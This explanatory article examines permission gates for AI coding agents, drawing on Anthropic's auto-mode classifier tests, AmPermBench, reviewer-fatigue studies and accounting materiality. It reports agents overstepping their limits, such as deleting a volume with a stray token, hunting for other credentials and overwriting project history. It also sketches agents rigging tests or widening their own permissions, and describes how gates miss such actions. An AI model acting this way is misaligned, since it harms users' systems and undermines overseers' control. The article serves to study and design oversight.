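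- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to live systems or changing a shared resource that the agent didn't create

It then checks a short list of exceptions for harmless actions that match a rule, such as installing a software package that the project already lists as a requirement, or uploading work to the branch (the separate line of code changes) that the session is using. Finally, it checks what the user authorized. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than an order.

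The PocketOS deletion happened in Cursor, but it is a useful test of this design. The first tier would have let the agent read the file that contained the token. The web request that used the token would have gone to the classifier. That request contained "volumeDelete", and the user had not mentioned deleting a volume. One of the incidents Anthropic used to design the gate is very similar. In that case, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

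When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. Codex has a similar limit of three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews within a turn, so old denials eventually stop counting. These limits help against an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but not when harmful actions get through, because only denials count.

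Auto mode began as a research preview for one group of customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, while Enterprise customers could still choose. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. The classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even on request. It also receives some facts it used to lack, such as whether an upload's destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

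### Errors in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second contained 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many disguised.

| Test set | What the figure measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
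|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the gate tolerable by reducing the number of harmless calls the classifier wrongly blocks from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. That is roughly one false alarm in a task of 300 harmless calls, and the agent usually retries without interrupting the user. At this rate, an agent would need to make about 5,000 harmless calls to reach 20 denials from false alarms alone.

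But the second stage more than doubles the misses among real overeager actions. Because it runs only on actions that the first stage has flagged, every additional miss is an action that the first stage caught and the second allowed. These additional misses make up about three-fifths of the 17% miss rate. Anthropic could have kept the lower miss rate by accepting over 20 times as many false alarms, but it judged that users wouldn't tolerate them. That choice is reasonable for everyday programming but questionable for a live database. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

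The 17% is a rough figure because it amounts to about nine actions out of 52. It may also be too low, since the 52 include only actions that a person or a later check detected, and the classifier may well do worse on those that went undetected.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the gate with synthetic failures inserted into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to a set of attacks that Anthropic never received, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

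Another commissioned test compared auto mode with Codex's Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. Nearly all of the difference comes from the models, since with no gate the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop.

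### Auto mode against manual approval

How much a 17% miss rate matters depends on what the gate replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who used to run Claude Code with no approvals, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who read every request carefully. Few people read that carefully, and in a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

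From May to June 2026, Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponded to damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

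This is encouraging but doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if the gate prevented nothing. Because they cover only flagged sessions, the percentages also don't measure how often an ordinary session goes badly. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that auto mode is much worse than the approvals people give in practice.

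### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

The most critical evidence comes from outside the company. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each asks an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart unhealthy services, or remove old stored files. The prompts vary in how clearly they state the request, how many objects the description could match, and whether the system involved is low-impact or high-impact.

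Every prompt comes with a list of the objects the agent may touch, which the researchers derived from a fixed policy. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers only the user's own job for that ticket, although the cluster also holds jobs with very similar names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in auto mode, in isolated containers with simulated tools, and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged whether each action had stayed within the list, and a person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

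| | Actions beyond permission | Missed | Actions within permission | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Exempt from checking | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The gate missed 81.0% of all unauthorized actions and 70.3% of the ones its classifier examined. It also blocked nearly a third of the legitimate actions it examined, so simply shifting the threshold wouldn't have fixed it. On high-impact systems, the classifier was stricter but not much better at telling unauthorized actions from legitimate ones. False alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the chores safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate.

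The gate did worst on the actions that looked smallest, missing 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it used the widest description. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation rather than checking whether each target belongs to the user. They caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the pattern, which is much weaker within individual tasks.

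These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because a gate's miss rate depends on the cases used to test it. For example, a hypothetical gate that misses 10% of blatant oversteps and 75% of subtle ones would miss 16.5% overall if 90% of the oversteps were blatant, but 68.5% if 90% were subtle. The two real tests also differ in how subtle their oversteps are. Anthropic's 52 cases were conspicuous enough for somebody to object to them, while AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, with names that differ by a few characters, and gives the classifier no list of who owns what.

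The 81.0% figure covers one agent model, four simulated chores and the product as it stood in April 2026. It doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in everyday work, and the paper doesn't present it that way. It is still a good reason not to rely on the 17% figure when instructions are loose and many similar objects belong to different people.

### Three kinds of error

The misses in these tests have three different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

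Some actions never reach the classifier because the designers exempted their whole category. In AmPermBench, edits to project files made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), and 51 of them went beyond what the user had permitted. The classifier never examined these edits, so the mistake lies in how auto mode defines "consequential". It treats an edit as harmless based on where the file is, on the assumption that a programmer can review and reverse it later. That works well for source code, which does nothing until somebody runs it, but badly for a file that other systems act on, because an edit also affects whatever depends on the file and may take effect before anybody reviews it.

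A better classifier can't fix this, since it would never receive the action. Sending every edit to the classifier would fix it, but would add delay and false alarms to the most common thing a coding agent does. It seems wiser to keep the exemption but limit it to files that nothing outside the project depends on. Every gate with an exempt category has the same weakness, including the one in Codex, where about 93% of the actions in OpenAI's illustration ran without review. The exemption may be right nearly every time, but an error rate measured only on reviewed actions can't show whether it is.

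In other cases the classifier checks a dangerous action but labels it harmless. The usual remedy is to give the classifier more information, such as who owns a job. Caper gets this information by running the command first, and Anthropic's newer checks on unsaved work and public destinations provide it for a few common cases.

The classifier can also identify an action as dangerous but wrongly treat it as approved by the user. Anthropic found this in most of the misses it examined. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrote the project's history. The classifier detected the overwriting but treated the vague request as consent. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm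 than good.

Nobody has determined how many of AmPermBench's other 64 misses came from each of these last two causes, which need different fixes. If the classifier lacked the information that a job belonged to somebody else, it needs access to the list of owners, but if it had that information and interpreted "my stale jobs" too broadly, it needs to ask the user. Anthropic's classifier is never supposed to approve sending data outside, even with the user's consent, so a user who wants the transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

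## Setting the threshold when reviewers' attention is limited

When it is unclear whether the user wants an action, a gate can request approval, but approval fatigue makes the answers less reliable as the number of requests grows. The right threshold therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the action.

### A rule for a single request

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a loss L. If it runs unchecked, the expected loss is p × L. If a reviewer looks at it first and catches harmful actions with probability d, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the review costs c. The review is worthwhile when it prevents more than it costs:

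p × d × L > c

The cutoff for p is therefore c / (d × L). Suppose the possible loss is $10,000 and a review costs $2, which is one minute of a programmer's time at $120 an hour. If the reviewer catches half of all harmful actions, the gate should send an action for review whenever its chance of harm is above 0.04%. The cutoff rises to 0.4% if the reviewer catches only one in 20.

The rule leaves out wrongful blocks. If the reviewer refuses a harmless action with probability w, and each refusal costs b, the right-hand side becomes c + (1 − p) × w × b. A 3% chance of a $20 delay would add about 60 cents to every review. The rule also needs a price for every loss, and people won't agree on one for a leaked medical record, especially if the patient gains nothing from the time saved. Someone also has to estimate p for rare events, so the rule is more useful for comparing gates than for calculating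 an exact cutoff.

A less obvious problem is that the rule treats d as fixed. If each request makes the reviewer a little less careful with the next ones, its total burden is c plus the protection lost on those later requests.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic measured d in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

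The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the decline were steady, each prompt would lower the testers' catch rate, d, by about a quarter of a percentage point.

That can change the decision. Suppose 50 requests are still to come, each with a 0.2% chance of a $10,000 loss, for a total expected loss of $1,000. Reviewing one more request before them would cost $2 in review time and about $2.40 in lost protection. If that request carried the same risk, a fresh reviewer would prevent $3.40 of expected loss by checking it (17% of $20). The request passes the simple rule, because $3.40 is more than $2, but fails when the lost protection is included, which raises the cost to about $4.40.

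The study can't show how attentive people are in their own work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch, and auto mode did far worse on the ambiguous tasks in AmPermBench. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this study. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these problems to reverse the result when the danger is obvious.

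In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. This is weak evidence, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users do push back on some requests, as the plan rejections show, but they may reject a harmless plan because they dislike its design.

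Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. 21% said this about reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% about using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to approve actions this way (61% against 67%). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Warning people about the risks may therefore do little to raise d.

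Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, which could also explain the additional approvals and fewer comments.

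Fatigue is only one reason d is low. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Some prompts also don't give the reviewer enough information to judge the action. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of misused files. In 80 of them the actions had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example showing only `python3 setup.py` and not the code in that script.

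### Why most flags are false alarms

A gate can save reviewers' attention by flagging only suspicious actions, but when dangerous actions are rare, most of those flags are false alarms. The table below assumes that ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous and applies two pairs of error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode.

| | Both stages (17% misses, 0.4% false alarms) | First stage alone (6.6% misses, 8.5% false alarms) |
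|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | about 8 | about 9 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 40 | about 849 |
| All flags | about 48 | about 858 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 1.1% |

In auto mode these flags go back to the agent, but suppose a person had to review them. Using the first stage alone would flag one more dangerous action, but the reviewer would have about 858 flags to read instead of 48. This would be safer only if the reviewer stayed at least 89% as good at spotting danger with the longer list. The testers' detection rate fell by about 70% over a session. If the reviewer's detection rate showed a similar drop, from 17% with the short list to 5% with the long one, they would stop 1.4 dangerous actions on average with the short list and 0.5 with the long one.

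The share of flags that are right follows from Bayes' theorem. For a base rate r, a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, it is:

r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

When r is tiny, f matters far more than m. Axelsson worked this out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example is a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and only about 2% at a rate of one in 1,000. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate would reduce the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

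Axelsson also cited research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. Even the better gate in the table does poorly by that standard, because five of every six of its flags are wrong. But 48 flags in 10,000 actions is only one or two in a task of 300 actions, and a user may tolerate that more easily than a guard tolerates false alarms.

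### How security teams sort their alerts

Security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks, have had this problem for decades. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts from one center over four years. Eleven attacks succeeded there in that time, about one for every ten million alerts.

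No team can read 79,000 alerts a day, so teams triage, or sort, them. Each alert gets a severity level, which determines how soon someone looks at it. Junior analysts check the alerts and escalate suspicious ones to more experienced colleagues. Suppression rules hide alerts that the team already knows are harmless, such as those from the company's own security scanner. Teams also group alerts about the same user or machine into one case, because five odd events on one laptop are more significant when reviewed together than separately.

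*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, builds on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which treats validating a report, ranking the incident and escalating it as separate jobs. Separating them is also useful when reviewing agents' actions, because a classifier may be good at recognizing a deletion but bad at deciding who should be told about it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a person.

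A user who clicks "always allow" in a coding agent is creating a suppression rule, usually in a hurry. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A safer rule would name one command and one folder, expire after a while, and leave the actions it covers in the record. Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to reject a whole approach rather than a single action, so that an agent refused permission to delete a folder with one command doesn't ask to delete it with another.

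Grouping could combine 30 requests to restart servers into one that lists all 30 servers. That saves 29 interruptions, but a tired reviewer can easily overlook a server that belongs to another team, so the request should list any such exception first. Grouping also reveals repetition, which some reporting rules for recurring incidents take into account.

In security monitoring, a false alarm can be a detection error or a benign trigger, where the tool correctly detects the behavior it looks for but the behavior is legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found in *99% False Positives* that analysts attribute most of their false alarms to benign triggers. When an agent deletes 200 files because the user asked it to, the deletion is a benign trigger. A better deletion detector would still flag it. To avoid the alarm, the gate needs information about what the user permitted.

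A team can also wait for more evidence before it reacts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting suits a suspicious login better than a deletion that finishes in nine seconds, unless the gate holds the deletion while the team waits.

### Experts disagree about severity

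Triage depends on severity levels, and people assign them inconsistently. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, is the usual way to grade software flaws. An evaluator rates a flaw on eight criteria, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. A formula then turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10, where 9.0 or higher is critical.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users each rate four flaws of common types. One of the eight ratings, Scope, covers whether damage can spread beyond the component that contains the flaw, which is close to the blast radius of an agent's action. Users split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope for all five flaws used to study it. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings from before. Years of experience with CVSS made no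 difference. People who knew the official documentation did better, but about 30% had never read it.

Agent actions may be just as hard to grade. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions, most chosen to be difficult. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for real ones, but their disagreement resembles the disagreement among CVSS users.

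A threshold such as "stop everything above 7.0" therefore looks more exact than it is, because which actions it stops depends on who scored them and when. CVSS also measures only severity, and FIRST, which maintains it, warns against using it to measure risk. Scores can still help order a queue, and 80% of the users in the survey found CVSS useful even though 85% found it inconsistent. The decision to stop an action is better based on facts that software can check, such as whether the target is a live system, whether a tested backup exists, or how many records the action would change. People will rarely disagree about whether an action meets such a criterion, even if they disagree about where to set it.

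### Are fewer requests safer?

When a reviewer's attention is limited, a gate that sends fewer actions for review could prevent more harm. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With the limit set at 50 requests, the least harm got through when the gate sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer. At that setting, 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. Two-thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous, so the 72% figure doesn't apply to everyday use. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, but the simulation does show that sending fewer requests helps only once the reviewer is overloaded.

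An experiment that gave people little time to tire had the opposite result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
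|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules the person had set for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model's requests covered all seven overreaching actions and only three others, yet people approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Participants did worse with their own rules. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them.

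The case against frequent requests still stands, because 18 actions are probably too few to exhaust anybody. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach because it wasn't part of the task. But the experiment shows that cutting the number of requests won't make people refuse more of the ones that remain.

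A higher threshold also lets more actions run unchecked, so a rare harm may go unnoticed until it happens. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so that on average one of them does. Reviewing them all costs $2,000. With a d of 5%, the reviews prevent $500 of expected loss, so the rule would let all the actions run unreviewed. With a d of 50%, the same reviews would prevent $5,000. An organization with inattentive reviewers should therefore try to improve the reviews before it raises the threshold.

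The rule accounts for rare disasters if someone has estimated the loss correctly. For a loss of $10 million, even a reviewer who catches only one harmful action in 20 is worth asking when the chance of harm is above one in 250,000. The danger comes from losses that nobody foresaw or that someone underestimated. A short list of actions that always require human review, such as deleting live data, protects against bad estimates of p and adds few requests if those actions are rare.

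A classifier can check the actions that fall below the threshold for human review. If an automatic check costs one cent and catches 83% of dangerous actions, it is worth running whenever the chance of a $10,000 loss is above about one in 830,000, ignoring wrongful blocks. Nearly every action meets that test, so the remaining decision is which ones the classifier should send to human reviewers.

A classifier doesn't tire, but it tends to repeat its mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that no model can supply context the user never gave, and that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the classifier in the same way. Having a person recheck everything the classifier allows is a poor remedy. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. It is better to have people review the cases where the classifier has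 low confidence about what the user wanted.

There are also ways to raise d. Wang and colleagues point to browser security warnings, which most people once ignored. Researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and many more people then heeded them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and keeping reviewers separate from those who benefit from an approval, neither of which a programmer working alone can do. A company could also measure d by occasionally planting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic's vendor did.

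Having reviewers approve a whole plan before work starts also reduces how often they are asked. It gives them more context, because they see the steps together instead of being interrupted for each command. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models where to put further checks within a task. After each step, the software either continues or asks the user to confirm that everything is still correct. Checking too often wastes the user's time, but an early mistake can spoil later steps if checks are too rare. The model minimizes the time the user spends getting the task done correctly, so it suits mistakes that somebody can fix. An irreversible step needs its own check even if the schedule doesn't call for one.

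A plan covers only what the agent expects to do, so a gate also has to require approval when the agent departs from its plan. Crane would have had no reason to reject a plan to fix a credential mismatch in staging, but the PocketOS agent would have departed from that plan by using the stray token. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested wanted it to check with them whenever it left the original plan.

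## Materiality in accounting as a model for the threshold

Auditors, like the people who review agents, have limited attention. A large company records millions of transactions a year, and its auditors can examine only some of them. They therefore look for material errors, meaning errors that would matter to someone who relies on the accounts, such as an investor deciding whether to buy shares. Courts and standard setters have spent decades working out how to recognize material errors. Much of that work concerns errors that are small but still serious, a problem that also arises when deciding which agent actions to gate.

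### Why accounts tolerate some error

Accounts can't be perfectly accurate, because many of the figures in them are estimates. A company can count its cash exactly, but it has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay. Finding and correcting every tiny error would also cost more than it was worth.

Reporting too much can also do harm, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *TSC Industries, Inc., et al. v. Northway, Inc* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five people on its ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the document sent to shareholders omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. An appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme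 Court found this threshold too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A gate that stops every agent action that might matter likewise gives a reviewer too many trivial actions to check.

Under the Court's stricter standard, an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. It must have significantly altered the "total mix" of information, though it need not have changed the vote. The omitted fact about the chairman was not obviously material by that test, because the document had prominently disclosed the 34% stake and the five directors. How much a fact matters therefore depends on what the reader already knows. Similarly, a request to restart another server adds little if the reviewer has just approved a list that includes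 that server, but a request to restart one outside the list deserves attention.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting rules for US companies, adopted a similar test in its Concepts Statement No. 2 in 1980. Under that test, an error or omission is material if, in the circumstances, it is large enough that it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) treats the two tests as the same in substance.

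Standard setters have since revised their definitions, but the wordings still differ. *What Makes an Audit Issue “Material”?*, an article by the accounting firm Weaver, notes that the FASB's definition, which uses the word "probable", no longer matched the international accounting definition or the one in US auditing standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies, quotes the Supreme Court's test in its standard AS 2105. The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, later adopted a new definition, as Becker reported in *AICPA adopts new definition of materiality*. International auditing standards set a lower bar, covering errors that "could reasonably be expected to influence" readers' economic decisions.

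The wording of a gate's threshold matters too. A rule that stops any action that "could" cause harm stops nearly everything, but one that stops an action only when harm is "probable" would allow a deletion with a one-in-20 chance of hitting the live database.

### Why 5% is only a first step

By the 1990s, many companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that an error below 5% was immaterial unless the circumstances were egregious, such as theft by senior managers. The SEC's staff addressed this rule of thumb in a bulletin, which gives the staff's views and is not a rule of the Commission. In their example, a company's errors together overstate its net income by 4%, but no single item is wrong by more than 5%, so the managers and the auditor conclude that the accounts are acceptable. The staff replied that a percentage is a reasonable first step, but that relying on it exclusively "has no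 basis in the accounting literature or the law".

Suppose a company has sales of $500 million and a loss of $1 million. If it overstates its sales by $2 million, or 0.4%, it reports a profit of $1 million instead.

The Supreme Court has also rejected a statistical cutoff. In a 2011 case, investors sued the drug company Matrixx for failing to disclose reports of side effects. The justices unanimously refused to make statistical significance the test of whether such information was material, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*.

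The SEC's staff listed nine circumstances that may make a small error material. The table pairs each with an invented agent action. The same concern applies directly to the agent in four cases, and the other five are only analogies.

| What may make a small error material | A small agent action of the same kind | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely, so an error is harder to excuse | Paying the wrong amount when the invoice states the right one | Direct |
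| It hides a change in earnings or another trend | Deleting error reports, so that a failing service looks stable | Analogy |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | Changing a test so that faulty code passes | Analogy |
| It turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | Changing one setting, so that a private folder becomes public | Analogy |
| It concerns an especially important part of the business | Editing one line of the system that handles all logins | Analogy |
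| It affects compliance with regulations | Deleting a file that the law requires the company to keep | Direct |
| It affects compliance with a loan agreement or other contract | Sending a client's data to a supplier that the contract excludes | Direct |
| It increases managers' pay | Widening the agent's own permissions | Analogy |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | Erasing the record of an illegal payment | Direct |

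The factors about regulations and contracts carry over unchanged because a company has the same duties whether a person or an agent acts for it. The factor about pay fits least closely, since an agent has no bonus to gain and may widen its permissions only because a command failed. In both cases, though, the party subject to a limit has loosened it. Auto mode already has rules that block turning off logging and changing the agent's own permissions, and neither rule depends on a dollar amount.

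International auditors use a similar list in ISA 450, which New Zealand's standard setter, the XRB, publishes as *Evaluation of Misstatements Identified during the Audit* (2026), but they may still find that an error on the list is immaterial. A gate can use the table in the same way, by sending a matching action for review whatever its size, without automatically blocking it.

The SEC's staff also treated intent as evidence of materiality. If managers misstate a small amount on purpose, such as to keep an error just below a known threshold, they presumably expect it to matter to investors. Intent is harder to judge for an agent, because its explanation of why it acted is weak evidence. Its behavior is more useful, such as whether it tried another route to the same result after a gate blocked the first.

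Companies have to judge each error separately and then all of them together, and they can't offset one error against another. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct but its revenue is still wrong. Likewise, an agent that pays one supplier $10,000 too much and another $10,000 too little has spent the right total but has made two mistakes. Errors carried over from earlier years count too, and the SEC's staff gave further guidance on them in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108.

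Records have a separate and stricter test. US securities law requires public companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in "reasonable detail", whether or not the amounts are material. An error too small to matter to investors can therefore still break the law, especially if managers knowingly leave it in the books. What counts as reasonable depends partly on cost. The SEC's staff didn't expect companies to spend heavily on correcting small errors, but saw little excuse for leaving one that was inexpensive to fix. Similarly, an agent's action can be far too small to stop but still worth logging if doing so takes little effort.

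### Three amounts instead of one

Auditors still need amounts to plan their work, and international standards define three levels. Overall materiality applies to the accounts as a whole. Performance materiality is a lower amount that auditors use during the audit. The "clearly trivial" level is lower still, and auditors don't have to keep a list of errors below it.

XRB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2011), New Zealand's edition of ISA 320, explains why auditors need the middle level. If they looked only for errors that were material on their own, several smaller ones could add up to a material total, and auditors would have no margin for errors they failed to find. Aggregation risk is the probability that these smaller and undetected errors together exceed the overall amount. The PCAOB calls the working threshold tolerable misstatement, and the Center for Audit Quality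 (CAQ) notes that auditors should also determine it for individual locations or business units. A company could similarly set a separate limit for each department's agents.

"Clearly trivial" is a much stricter description than "immaterial". Under ISA 450, clearly trivial errors must be of a wholly different, smaller order of magnitude than material ones, or of a wholly different nature, and must remain inconsequential when added together. The auditor lists any error that might not be clearly trivial.

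Suppose a company's agents pay its suppliers, and the owners can tolerate losses of $100,000 a month from the agents' mistakes.

| Level | Amount | How the company uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | $100,000 a month | Above this total, the owners would stop the agents and reconsider how they use them |
| Working | $60,000 | A payment that could lose this much needs approval, and all checks tighten once known losses reach this total |
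| Trivial | $5,000 | Smaller losses stay in the log, but nobody adds them to the monthly total |

In the first three weeks, staff find mistaken payments that lost $22,000, $18,000 and $9,000, a total of $49,000, so the agents carry on as before. A fourth mistake costs $14,000, which brings the total to $63,000. The company is still $37,000 below its limit, but it may need that margin for mistakes that nobody has found. It should start requiring approval for smaller payments too, and look for more errors like the four it knows about. Auditors do much the same under ISA 450, which requires them to consider changing their plan when the errors they have listed approach overall materiality.

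These amounts don't protect the company completely. Two mistaken payments of $55,000 would each go through without approval and together lose $110,000. In an audit, performance materiality mainly guides how thoroughly auditors search, so a company that uses it as a cutoff for single payments may need a lower figure. The trivial level has a similar weakness, because 21 mistakes of $4,900 would lose $102,900 without entering the running total. Under ISA 450, those errors wouldn't count as trivial. An agent that makes 5,000 payments a month therefore needs a much lower trivial level than one that makes 50.

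Most of the percentages behind such amounts are conventions. ISA 320 mentions 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a nonprofit, but only as examples. The working threshold here is 60% of the overall amount, which is within the 50% to 90% range in large audit firms' manuals, according to research cited in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019). The trivial level is 5% of the overall amount, but ISA 450 sets no percentage for it. The $100,000 can't come from an accounting standard because it depends on what this company can afford to lose.

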